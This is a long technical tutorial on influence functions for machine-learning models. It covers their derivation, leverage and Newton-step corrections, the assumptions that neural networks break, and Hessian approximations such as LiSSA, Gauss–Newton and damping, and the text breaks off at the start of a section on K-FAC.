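# Influence functions: measuring how a trained model responds to changed inputs and changed training data

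## Which change is being measured, and the background needed

Influence functions are formulas that estimate how a statistical model would change if the data it was fitted to changed slightly. They come from robust statistics, the study of how errors in data and assumptions affect results. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have used them to link neural networks' predictions to individual training examples. Related measures apply similar mathematics to the input of a trained model. Both use derivatives, so neither requires retraining the model.

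Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a classifier to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. They used 900 training images of each kind, and the classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. Suppose one of the nine errors is a fish labeled "dog". To understand the error, someone could ask which of the 1,800 training images led to it. They could also ask how small a change to the photograph would turn the answer into "fish", with the training data left as it is. Both questions are about the effect of a small change, but they need different calculations, and it is easy to run the wrong one.

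### Parameters, loss and derivatives

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. The loss L is a number that is high when the model's output for an example is far from the correct one. Training adjusts the parameters to try to minimise the average of L over all the training examples.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how quickly its slopes change as the parameters move. At the lowest point of the average loss, the slopes are all zero, and the Hessian describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. A small change in the data can move the lowest point a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly moves it where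 the loss rises steeply.

A model with one parameter illustrates this. Suppose the training examples are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the model is a single number θ, and the loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 3, where the gradients of the loss on the four examples are 2, 1, 0 and −3. These add up to zero, as they must at a minimum. The Hessian is 1.

If the 6 has an adjustable weight w while the other three numbers keep weight 1, the best θ is (6 + 6w)/(3 + w), which has a slope of 0.75 at w = 1. A first-order estimate of the change in θ is this slope multiplied by the change in w. If the weight rises to 1.04, the estimate of θ is 3.03 and the exact answer is 3.0297. If the weight falls to zero, which removes the 6, the estimate is 2.25 and the exact answer is 2. The second estimate is less accurate because it follows the straight line that touches the curve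 at w = 1, and the gap between the line and the curve grows as w moves away from 1.

Removing a whole example is a large change when there are only four examples, but a small one when there are a thousand. If a thousand numbers have a mean of 3, removing one 6 changes the mean by −0.003003, and the first-order estimate is −0.003. The error is a thousandth of the true effect, compared with a quarter in the four-example case. This is the main reason to hope that derivatives can approximate the effect of removing an example when the training set is large.

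Adding up the estimates for single examples is not reliable for large groups. Suppose the thousand numbers are 250 copies each of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and we remove all the sixes. The 250 separate estimates add up to a shift of 0.75, but the mean actually shifts by 1. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe the same pattern in more complex models, where related training examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their single effects. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate changes on this scale, such as how all the patients from one hospital affect a medical model.

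### Weight, content and input

The estimates in use differ in what they perturb.

**The weight of a training example.** Researchers usually want the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in a model's behaviour after retraining without one training example z. *Under the Influence* (2026) identifies this as the target of influence functions. Measuring it directly for every example means training one model on all the data and another for each omission, or 1,801 models for the 1,800 training examples of dogs and fish. Koh and Liang instead use the gradients on z and a query z', together with the inverse of the Hessian, to calculate how fast the loss on z' changes as z gains a tiny amount of weight ε in the training objective. Each of the n training examples has weight 1/n in the average loss, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n.

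The change can also be to **the content of a training example**, where the example stays in the training set but its label, pixels or words are different. Koh and Liang model such an edit as moving a little weight from the original example z to the edited version. The weight can move smoothly even when the edit is discrete, so the method also covers a new label or a replaced word. For small changes in pixel values, they can instead use a mixed derivative, which measures how the gradient on z changes as its pixels change. This gives the direction in which to alter z to raise the loss on z' fastest.

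Koh and Liang used that direction to attack their own classifier, retraining it after each step and keeping the edits too small to see. For each of the 591 test images that the classifier had got right, they searched separately for a training image they could alter to flip the prediction, leaving the test image itself unchanged. Altering one training image flipped the prediction for 335 of the test images, and altering ten flipped it for all but one.

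**The input of a finished model** can change while its training data and parameters stay fixed. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. Networks can be very sensitive to such alterations, and *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) mentions the smallest distortion that changes the answer as one popular measure of robustness. Finding that distortion exactly requires a search. A derivative takes less computation and gives a local measure, the rate at which the output changes as the input begins to change. The paper's own local influence measure, FI, is of this kind. The same calculation applies to the misclassified fish, where the change of interest is one that corrects the answer.

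| What changes | Question | Derivative needed | Do the parameters move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a training example z | Which training examples led to this prediction? | Loss on z' with respect to the weight of z, from both gradients and the Hessian | Yes |
| Content of z | Would an edited z have led to a different prediction? | As above, with the mixed derivative of the loss on z in place of its gradient (for small edits) | Yes |
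| Input of a finished model | How small a change to this input alters the answer? | Output with respect to the input | No |

For changes to the training data, "yes" in the last column refers to what would happen if the model were retrained. The estimate predicts the effect without retraining, so one can check it by retraining the model and comparing. This check doesn't apply to a changed input, where one runs the model on the altered image and looks at the output.

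### Which sign means helpful

In this report, a positive influence score I(z, z') means that giving the training example z more weight lowers the loss on the query z'. Training examples with large positive scores are helpful for that query, and those with large negative scores are harmful. For the query 5 in the four-number model, the training examples 1, 2, 3 and 6 have scores of −4, −2, 0 and 6. Removing the 6, a helpful example, raises the loss on the query from 2 to 4.5. Removing the 1 instead, a harmful example, lowers the loss from 2 to 0.89.

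Papers differ in their sign conventions. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same sign as here, and call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also treats a positive score as reinforcing the behaviour under study. Koh and Liang define influence as the derivative of the loss itself, so helpful examples have negative scores, and they add a minus sign when ranking images by helpfulness. Computing a training example's score on itself can show which convention unfamiliar code uses. If the Hessian is positive definite (the average loss curves upward in every direction), this score should be positive under the convention used here and negative under Koh and Liang's.

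The sign of an influence score also depends on the query's label. If the misclassified photograph carries its true label, "fish", the training images that led to the error are harmful and have negative scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd's definition also allows a query to carry a label other than the true one. If the photograph is labelled "dog" instead, and there are only two classes, all the signs reverse and the same training images count as helpful, because they moved the model towards "dog".

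A training image can be helpful without resembling the test image. For a fish image that the classifier labeled correctly, Koh and Liang found that some of the most helpful training images were photographs of dogs.

### Origins in regression diagnostics

The idea is much older than neural networks. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what the abstract calls "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". An estimator is any rule that turns data into a number, such as the mean. The practical motive was that real data contain errors. *Robust statistics* (Hampel, 2001) estimates that gross errors typically make up between 1 and 10 percent of routine scientific data. The influence curve describes how a result responds to slight changes in such data. For severe contamination, Hampel used a separate, global measure called the breakdown point, which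 is the largest fraction of arbitrary errors that a statistic can tolerate before it becomes useless. It is zero for the mean and one half for the median. Replacing the 6 in the example above with 6,000 raises the mean to 1,501.5 but leaves the median at 2.5.

At about the same time statisticians were asking which single observation mattered most to a fitted regression line. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed measuring how far the estimated coefficients move when one observation goes, scaled by the uncertainty of the estimate. For linear regression no refitting is necessary. Cook's distance is

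D = (t²/p) · v/(1 − v),

where p is the number of coefficients, t is the observation's studentized residual (its distance from the fitted line divided by the standard error of that distance), and v is its leverage, the weight that the observation has in determining its own fitted value. An observation can therefore matter because the model fits it badly or because it lies far from the others, and the two need not coincide. Cook's first example was a set of yearly employment figures from 1947 to 1962. The year with the largest studentized residual was 1956, but its distance was only 0.23. The most influential year was 1951, at 0.61. Sorting the data by how badly the model fits them would have pointed to the wrong year.

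Deletion compares only two cases, an observation at full weight and the same observation absent. *Assessment of Local Influence* (Cook, 1986) varies the weight continuously, and can also vary other parts of the model, such as the explanatory variables. The paper opens with two hypothetical observations, A and B, whose removal would have exactly the same effect. But slightly reducing B's weight from full changes the fit far more than the same reduction for A. The curvatures Cook gives correspond to a leverage of 0.95 for A and 0.01 for B. Because A's leverage is so high, the fitted line stays close to it until almost all its weight is gone.

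This is a second way a derivative can mislead about removal, and a larger training set alone does not fix it. In least-squares regression, the first-order estimate of the shift in the coefficients equals the true shift multiplied by 1 − v, where v is the removed point's leverage. The estimate recovers 99 percent of the effect of removing B but only 5 percent of the effect of removing A. In the four-number model, each number has leverage ¼, so the estimate is 0.75 when the true shift is 1. *A diagnostic procedure based on local influence* proves that, for changes in case weights, Cook's local measure and Cook's distance become equivalent as the sample grows. This is reassuring for ordinary observations but not for unusual ones, which are often the ones an investigator is looking for.

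Local influence is also relevant to the question about the photograph, because it allows perturbations to any part of the model, including an input. Shu and Zhu's measure for neural networks extends later work on local influence.

Koh and Liang brought influence functions for changes in training data to modern machine learning. Earlier statistical work had mostly dealt with very small problems, such as one they cite from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Their first test, a classifier of handwritten digits, had 55,000 training examples and 7,840 parameters, and they went on to convolutional networks. The two obstacles had been the computation needed for second derivatives and the theory's assumptions that the average loss is smooth with a single lowest point and that the model has reached it. Koh and Liang reduced the computation by never forming the Hessian explicitly, and argued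 from experiments that the estimates stay useful when the assumptions fail. How far that holds is still disputed. *Under the Influence* points out that neural networks usually violate the assumptions, because their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions and training rarely runs until the parameters settle.

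## Deriving the effect of a changed training example

Changing one training example's weight or content moves the minimum of the average loss, but the gradient is still zero at the new minimum. Both formulas in this section come from differentiating this zero-gradient condition.

### Changing an example's weight

Let R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) be the average loss over the n training examples. Now give one of them, z, a little extra weight ε. Training would then minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the minimum moves to a new place θ(ε), where

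∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε is zero too. Here ε acts both as a multiplier and through θ(ε), and the product and chain rules give

[∇²R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 the second term in the brackets vanishes, and the first is the Hessian H. Solving for the derivative gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

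Giving z more weight pushes the parameters along −∇L(z), the direction that lowers the loss on z. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the push larger in directions where the training loss curves less.

The query's loss depends on ε only through the parameters, so its derivative is the query's gradient multiplied by dθ/dε:

dL(z')/dε = −∇L(z')ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) = −I(z, z').

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, which brings its total weight to zero. (The remaining losses are still divided by n and not by n − 1, but this doesn't move the minimum.) Multiplying both derivatives by −1/n gives the first-order estimates for removal:

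change in θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z), change in L(z') ≈ I(z, z')/n.

Removing a helpful example therefore raises the query's loss. Some papers sum the training losses instead of averaging them, which makes the Hessian n times larger and removes the factor 1/n from their formulas.

Koh and Liang tested what each factor contributes in a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. The gradient on a training image is small when the model already classifies that image confidently. When they left this factor out, many images with almost no influence got large scores. When they left out H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared to help a test 7 and every 1 appeared to harm it. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative, and the sign depended only on the labels. With H⁻¹ restored, many of the harmful images were 7s.

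### Changing an example's content

Suppose that z stays in the training set but someone edits it, turning it into z̃. The derivation is the same, except that weight ε now moves from z to z̃, so that training would minimise R(θ) + ε L(z̃, θ) − ε L(z, θ). Moving the full weight, ε = 1/n, gives

change in θ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z̃) − ∇L(z)].

The edit itself need not be small. (One line of Koh and Liang's paper has this sign reversed. The formula for small edits that follows it there is correct.)

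If the edit is a small shift δ in the input x, the difference between the two gradients is approximately [∇ₓ∇_θ L(z)] δ. The matrix in brackets is the mixed derivative. It has a row for each parameter and a column for each input feature, and each entry is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes as one feature changes. Substituting it gives

change in L(z') ≈ −(1/n) ∇L(z')ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇ₓ∇_θ L(z)] δ.

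The expression to the left of δ is a list of numbers, one for each feature of the training example z. Each number is the rate at which the query's loss would change with that feature. For a small change in a numerical label, the derivative with respect to y replaces the derivative with respect to x.

We can use these numbers to find which part of a training example matters. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after deliberately removing all but four young children from the training data. Three of the four had returned. The model then wrongly classified many children in the test set. The learned weights did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. The mixed derivative for the four training children showed that this feature contributed a lot to their influence.

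### A worked example with three points

We fit the model y = θx, with loss ½(y − θx)², to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The best slope is Σxy/Σx² = 23/14 ≈ 1.643. The gradient of the loss at each point is −x(y − θx), giving 0.643, 2.571 and −3.214, which sum to zero. The second derivative at each point is x², so H is the average of 1, 4 and 9, or 14/3.

For the removal of the third point the formula gives

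change in θ ≈ (1/3) × (3/14) × (−3.214) = −0.230,

which predicts a slope of 1.413. The two remaining points lie exactly on the line y = x, so the true slope after removal is 1.000. The estimate has the right sign but covers only 36 percent of the shift.

The query (4, 4) lies on the same line as the first two points. The fitted model predicts 6.571, giving a loss of 3.306 and a gradient of 10.286. The influence score of the third point is 10.286 × (3/14) × (−3.214) = −7.085, so the point is harmful, and the formula predicts that removing it lowers the query's loss by 2.362. The loss actually falls by 3.306, to zero. This estimate is closer than the one for θ only because two errors partly cancel. The formula underestimates the shift in θ, but it also assumes that the query's loss keeps falling at its initial rate, although the curve flattens as θ approaches 1. With the correct shift in θ,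 the same linear approximation would predict a fall of 6.612, twice the real one.

For edits to the third point, the mixed derivatives are −x = −3 for its label and 2θx − y = 3.857 for its input. Multiplying each by −(1/3) × (3/14) gives

dθ/dy = 3/14 ≈ 0.214, dθ/dx ≈ −0.276.

Raising the label increases the slope, while moving the point to the right decreases it. If x goes from 3 to 3.1, the formula and refitting both give a slope of 1.615. If x goes to 4, the formula gives 1.367 and refitting gives 1.381. For the label, the formula is exact for a change of any size, because the best slope, (5 + 3y)/14, is linear in y.

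The label derivative also explains why the estimate for removal was so small. At x = 3 the model predicts 4.929, which is 1.071 below the label. Lowering the label from 6 to 4.929 would change the slope by 0.214 × (−1.071) = −0.230, the same as the estimate for removal. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, prove that for squared error and logistic loss, among others, the effect of an example's weight equals the effect of its label multiplied by its residual, the label minus the prediction. To first order, deleting a point is therefore the same as moving its label onto the current fit. But a point at (3, 4.929) would still keep the slope higher than the other two points alone would. To match a real deletion, the label would have to drop to 3, which is what the other two points predict at x = 3. That would change the slope by 0.214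 × (−3) = −0.643, the full shift.

Influence scores are therefore also a poor guide to the effect of changing a label. An example that the model fits perfectly has a residual of zero and so a score of zero, but changing its label could still change the model. Geertsema and Geertsema randomly shifted training labels in three tabular datasets, the largest with a million examples, and refitted small neural networks each time. They scored each method by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the resulting changes in the model and 0 for always guessing the average change. The label derivative scored at least 0.99 on every dataset, and ordinary influence scored below zero. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the label derivative scored 0.92 and ordinary influence scored −0.20. A further defect of the influence score in classification is that it predicts the same effect whichever class the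 label is changed to.

They also applied the method to California house prices, using data in which every value above $500,000 is recorded as $500,001. They asked how a model's predictions would change if those recorded values had been 20 percent higher. Compared with the results of an actual refit, the label derivative's estimates had an R² of 0.99, while those from ordinary influence had an R² of 0.24.

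### Leverage and the missing curvature

The algebra gives the same explanation. In the differentiated condition, the term ε ∇²L(z) dropped out at ε = 0. This term is the curvature that z itself contributes to the average loss, and removing z takes that curvature away along with its pull. Keeping the term and setting ε = −1/n gives

change in θ ≈ (1/n) [H − (1/n) ∇²L(z)]⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This is one step of Newton's method, which replaces the loss with the quadratic that has the same slope and curvature, then moves to its minimum. A least-squares loss is quadratic, so the step is exact for the three points. The remaining curvature is 14/3 − 9/3 = 5/3, so the step is (1/3) × (3/5) × (−3.214) = −0.643.

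A new matrix inverse for every example would be expensive, but many models don't need one. In linear and logistic regression, the curvature from one example has the form w·xxᵀ, where w is 1 for least squares and p(1 − p) for a logistic model that predicts probability p. A standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, then turns the new inverse into a division:

change in θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z) / (1 − h), with h = (w/n) xᵀ H⁻¹ x.

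Here h is the leverage, written v in Cook's distance. For the model y = θx, it is x²/Σx², which is 9/14 for the third point. Dividing −0.230 by 1 − h = 5/14 gives the exact −0.643.

| Point removed | Leverage | Slope, first-order estimate | Slope, corrected (exact here) | Share of the shift recovered without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.07 | 1.689 | 1.692 | 93% |
| (2, 2) | 0.29 | 1.827 | 1.900 | 71% |
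| (3, 6) | 0.64 | 1.413 | 1.000 | 36% |

The first-order estimate is too small for all three points, and it is least accurate for the point whose removal moves the slope most. Removing the third point moves the slope 2.5 times as far as removing the second, but the uncorrected estimates give a ratio of only 1.25.

High leverage also makes a point's residual understate how poorly the other points predict it. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses the classical identity that, in linear regression, a point's residual equals 1 − h times the residual it would have if the model were fitted without it. The third point's residual is 1.071, but it would be 3 if the line were fitted to only the other two points.

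The gap is wider still for the effect of removing a point on that point's own loss. Removing the third point raises its loss by 3.93, while the first-order estimate is 0.74. Dividing by 1 − h brings the estimate to 2.07, which is still too low because the loss curves upwards as the line moves away. For any loss that curves upwards, a straight-line estimate understates rises and overstates falls, which is why it overstated the fall for the query at (4, 4). Dorseuil and colleagues show that as the leverage approaches 1, the first-order estimate captures a share of the true rise that shrinks like 2(1 − h)², and the corrected estimate captures a share that shrinks like 2(1 − h). Cook's observation A has a leverage of 0.95, at which these shares are about half a percent and 10 percent.

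An estimate needs the leverage correction when the change to the training data alters the curvature of the loss. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) applies the correction to rankings fitted to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a form of logistic regression. Dropping a comparison reduces the curvature and adding one increases it, so both estimates include a leverage term. The estimate for reversing a comparison's winner doesn't, because the curvature in logistic regression depends on the predicted probability and not on the outcome.

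### Rescaled influence functions

Statisticians have used the Newton step for single deletions in logistic regression since at least 1981. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (NeurIPS 2025) turned it into a general replacement for influence functions. To estimate the effect of removing a group, they compute the corrected estimate for each example in it and add up the results. This avoids the new inverse that a true Newton step would need for every group. In logistic regression, each single-example correction takes one extra multiplication by H⁻¹.

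The correction matters most when a model has many parameters relative to its number of training examples. In linear or logistic regression without regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), the leverages of the n training examples add up to the number of parameters d, so the average leverage is d/n. Two of the paper's datasets have 512 features per example. Without regularisation, the average leverage would be 0.32 for the one with 1,600 sound recordings and 0.013 for the one with 40,000 film reviews. Regularisation lowers these figures because the penalty adds curvature that remains when an example is removed.

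Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on five classification tasks with images, emails and sound. In each, they removed groups of between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training set, retrained the model, and compared the real changes in predictions and losses with the estimates. Some groups were random, and others were clusters of similar examples or examples with high influence. They plot the results but give no single accuracy figure. In nearly every case, the rescaled estimates are close to the real changes and agree with the full Newton step, while ordinary influence is less accurate. In a separate test on film reviews, the rescaled and ordinary estimates agreed when the examples far outnumbered the features, and ordinary influence got worse as the researchers cut the number of examples. On the photographs of dogs and fish, where 2,048 features outnumber the 1,800 examples, ordinary influence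 was accurate only under strong regularisation. The rescaled estimates also had visible errors on the sound recordings and on some subsets of the reviews.

These results help explain why ordinary influence estimates often correlate well with the true effects but get their size wrong. If all the examples have similar leverage, the missing factor 1/(1 − h) is nearly the same for each, so the estimates are too small but in the right order. When leverage varies, the order can also be wrong. On a task separating cats from dogs, ordinary influence misranked some groups that the rescaled version ranked correctly.

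If only the ranking matters, however, the correction may add little. Dorseuil and colleagues used both estimates, calculated only for the network's last layer, to find the training examples most exposed to membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the top 5 percent by first-order score contained 62.2 percent of the examples most at risk, and the top 5 percent by corrected score contained 62.8 percent. For a network predicting house prices, the figures were 75.5 percent for the first-order score and 74.9 percent for the corrected score. The case for the correction is strongest when the size of an effect matters, or when a few examples have unusually high leverage.

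Correcting each example separately still leaves an error when a large group is removed. In the earlier example of a thousand numbers, removing all 250 sixes shifts the mean by 1, but the separate first-order estimates add up to 0.75. Each number has a leverage of only 0.001, so rescaling raises the sum to 0.751. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes also multiplying the sum by n/(n − k), where k is the number of examples removed. Here that factor is 1,000/750, which gives 1.001. The result is nearly exact because every number contributes the same curvature, so removing a quarter of them removes a quarter of the curvature. A random group in a real dataset also removes a roughly proportional share. In tests on simulated data and film reviews, using both corrections was much more accurate for large random groups than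 rescaling by leverage alone.

The same paper works out how the errors grow for logistic regression on simulated Gaussian data with d features. When one example is removed, the error is of order d/n² for the Newton step and d^(3/2)/n² for ordinary influence, ignoring logarithmic factors. The parameters shift by an amount of order √d/n, so the error as a share of the effect is roughly √d/n for the Newton step and d/n for ordinary influence, the latter again being the average leverage. The proof assumes that d is much smaller than √n, which excludes most of the settings where the correction is most important, though the authors expect similar behaviour beyond that range.

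### The assumptions, and which ones neural networks break

| Assumption | What the derivation uses it for | Does a typical neural network satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is smooth (it has second derivatives) | Differentiating the zero-gradient condition | Not everywhere, if its units have kinks |
| Training has reached a unique minimum | Setting the gradient to zero, and knowing where retraining would end | Usually not |
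| The Hessian is invertible | Solving for dθ/dε | Usually not |
| The change is small | Extending a derivative at ε = 0 to ε = −1/n | Only for examples with low leverage |

Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, which puts kinks in the loss. Influence can often still be estimated by smoothing the kinks. Koh and Liang tested this on a simpler model, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss. This loss falls in a straight line to zero and then stays there, so its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink and doesn't reflect how close an example is to it. Influence computed from this loss greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. They then kept the trained weights but calculated influence with a smooth approximation of the hinge loss. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation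 between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining was 0.95, and 0.91 with a much looser approximation.

The assumption of a unique minimum is harder to justify. Suppose the three-point model were y = abx, with two parameters instead of one slope. Any a and b whose product is 23/14 would fit equally well, so the lowest points would form a curve. The loss would be flat along that curve, and H would have no inverse. Deep networks have many such flat directions, and Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, name non-invertible Hessians as one of the main obstacles to using influence functions on these networks. If training stops early, the Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some directions (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*).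 In those directions, H⁻¹ reverses the sign of the estimated effect. The usual remedy is to use an approximation of H that has no negative eigenvalues and to add damping, which makes the inverse exist but changes what the score estimates.

Geertsema and Geertsema assume only a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible, so the derivation does not require a unique minimum. The formulas describe how that particular solution shifts, even if better ones exist elsewhere. This is why they started each refit from the trained parameters. A network retrained from a random start may settle at a different solution, which a derivative at the first solution cannot predict.

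When the size of the change is the problem, rescaling helps with high-leverage examples where the loss is close to quadratic over the distance that the parameters move. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it only on logistic regression, where all the other assumptions hold, mostly with features from frozen networks. Dorseuil and colleagues also worked mainly with the last layer. In the two settings where they also computed influence through the whole network, the full computation was slower and found fewer of the exposed examples than the last layer alone.

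## Computing the estimate for a large network

The formula for an influence score contains H⁻¹, and for a large network H is too big even to store. A model with p parameters has a p × p Hessian, which at four bytes per number takes up 0.25 gigabytes for the 7,840-parameter digit classifier in Koh and Liang's first test, 4 terabytes for a model with one million parameters, and 4 million terabytes for one with a billion. Inverting the billion-parameter model's Hessian would take on the order of p³ = 10²⁷ operations, or about 30,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

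But computing the score requires only the product of H⁻¹ with a vector. Because H is symmetric, one can solve for s = H⁻¹∇L(z') once per query and then take the dot product of s with the gradient on each training example. The computation has two parts, a solve for each query and a scan of the training gradients. The solve was the main obstacle for the networks of 2017, but for large language models the scan can take more computation, since it requires about as much as one pass of training.

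### Solving without forming the Hessian

The product Hv measures how the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. For a small number r, the gradient at θ + rv minus the gradient at θ, divided by r, approximates Hv. Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients during training, gives Hv exactly by differentiating the single number ∇R(θ)·v. This takes about as long as computing a gradient, and the result is a vector of only p numbers, or 4 gigabytes for a billion parameters.

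The method of conjugate gradients uses these products to solve for H⁻¹v. This is the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, because the gradient, Ht − v, is zero there. The algorithm searches for the minimum one direction at a time and chooses each new direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. Each iteration needs one product Ht over the whole training set. An exact answer can take p iterations, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. The method fails if the expression curves downwards in some direction, because it then has no minimum. It also works poorly with products estimated from small random batches of data.

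LiSSA, short for Linear-time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm, can work from such batches. It rests on the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which holds when a is between 0 and 2. The same series works for matrices, and the algorithm adds up its terms by repeating one step:

r₀ = v, rⱼ = v + (I − αH) rⱼ₋₁.

Here α is a step size, and αrⱼ approaches H⁻¹v as j grows. Each step needs one Hessian-vector product, which can be computed from a single training example. Koh and Liang ran 5,000 steps with one example each and averaged ten runs. These 50,000 products gave accurate scores without using all 55,000 training examples. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential examples.

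The step size α is hard to choose. To guarantee convergence, α times the largest curvature should stay below 1, but a small α slows progress in flat directions. Suppose α is 1 and H has a curvature of 0.5 in one direction and 0.005 in another. The first ten terms of the series recover 99.9 percent of the answer in the steep direction and 4.9 percent in the flat one. Recovering 99.3 percent in the flat direction takes a thousand terms. The solver must also start again for every query.

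In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the best step size for this kind of solver ranged from 0.01 to 1 across four datasets, and that the quality of the scores was very sensitive to the step size. They also cite published comparisons in which LiSSA's scores did worse than scores that ignore the curvature.

Downward curvature makes the solver diverge rather than converge slowly. With α = 1 and a curvature of −0.1 in some direction, each term of the series is 1.1 times the previous one in that direction. After 100 steps, the terms are almost 14,000 times as large as at the start.

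### The Gauss–Newton and Fisher substitutes

Both solvers need a matrix that never curves downwards, which the standard substitutes for H provide. A network turns parameters into outputs f, and the loss turns the outputs into a single number. Applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian into two terms:

H = average of Jᵀ Bf J + average of Σₖ (∂L/∂fₖ) ∇²fₖ.

J is the table of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and Bf holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix G is the first term alone. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, Bf has no negative eigenvalues, so G has none either.

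The two-parameter model y = abx from the earlier three-point example shows how the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix can differ. Suppose training stops at a = b = √2, where the slope is 2, above its best value of 23/14. In the direction where a rises and b falls by the same amount, the Hessian gives a curvature of −5/3. The Gauss–Newton matrix gives zero because moving in this direction doesn't change the product ab, or any prediction, to first order. At the minimum, the Hessian's second term vanishes for this model and the two matrices agree.

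More generally, the second term is zero if the outputs are linear in the parameters. Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, explain that in many other settings it shrinks as training accuracy improves, because the slopes ∂L/∂fₖ approach zero. They also report that multiplying a vector by the Hessian takes roughly as much work as four evaluations of the model, while multiplying by the substitute takes about three, since it needs only first derivatives of the network. The saving per product is modest, but LiSSA may need thousands of products.

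Computing the Fisher information matrix is another way to obtain G, because the two are equal for the common losses, including cross-entropy with the softmax outputs of a language model. For each training input, one draws a label from the model's predicted probabilities, computes the gradient of that label's log-probability, and multiplies the gradient by its transpose. The Fisher matrix is the average of these products.

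Some code uses the true training labels in place of the drawn ones, which produces a different matrix called the "empirical Fisher". If a logistic model gives a label a probability of 0.99, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's output is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, whatever the training label is. The empirical version gives 0.0001 if the training label agrees with the prediction and 0.98 if it doesn't. Well-fitted examples therefore contribute about a hundredth of their true curvature, and mislabelled ones contribute about a hundred times too much. But Deng and colleagues list several methods that use the empirical Fisher with promising results, so the difference doesn't always ruin the scores.

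### Choosing the damping

G can still have zero curvature in many directions, as it does for y = abx, so the solver adds damping and computes (G + λI)⁻¹v. Damping multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature σ by σ/(σ + λ). With λ = 0.01, a direction of curvature 1 keeps 99 percent of its contribution and a direction of curvature 0.001 keeps 9 percent.

If λ is too small, errors in the flattest directions can dominate the score. If λ is very large, the matrix is nearly λI and the score is approximately the dot product of the gradients divided by λ. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving the parameters away from their trained values.

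*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) sets λ separately for each layer, at 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue of that layer's approximate curvature. This is a sensible starting point because it adjusts to the layer's scale, whereas a fixed number copied from another model may be far too large or too small. Code that sums the losses over n training examples also needs a λ that is n times larger than code that averages them.

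Wang and colleagues show that stopping the LiSSA series after J terms is roughly equivalent to increasing the damping λ by 1/(αJ). For the flat direction in the earlier example, ten terms correspond to a damping of 0.1. That damping would recover 4.8 percent of the answer, close to the 4.9 percent that the series recovered. Two runs with the same λ but different numbers of terms therefore estimate different quantities.

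Researchers still disagree about whether the flat directions are worth keeping. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, assume that the average squared gradient in each direction is proportional to the curvature there. Under this assumption, every direction contributes about equally to an undamped score, so most of the score comes from flat directions if the network has many more of them than steep ones. Choe and colleagues treat damping as a soft filter that reduces the contribution of the flat directions, and use this to justify methods that discard them outright.

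Wang and colleagues tested such a filter on small classifiers for two image datasets. When they restricted the scores to directions of high curvature, agreement with retraining got worse. Heavy damping can therefore remove useful information, at least in networks of that size. It makes sense to recompute a few scores with λ ten times larger and ten times smaller. If the ranking changes a lot, λ needs checking against retrained models.

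### K-FAC and EK-FAC

An iterative solver repeats its work for every query. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) instead approximates G once per model, using a matrix that is easy to invert.

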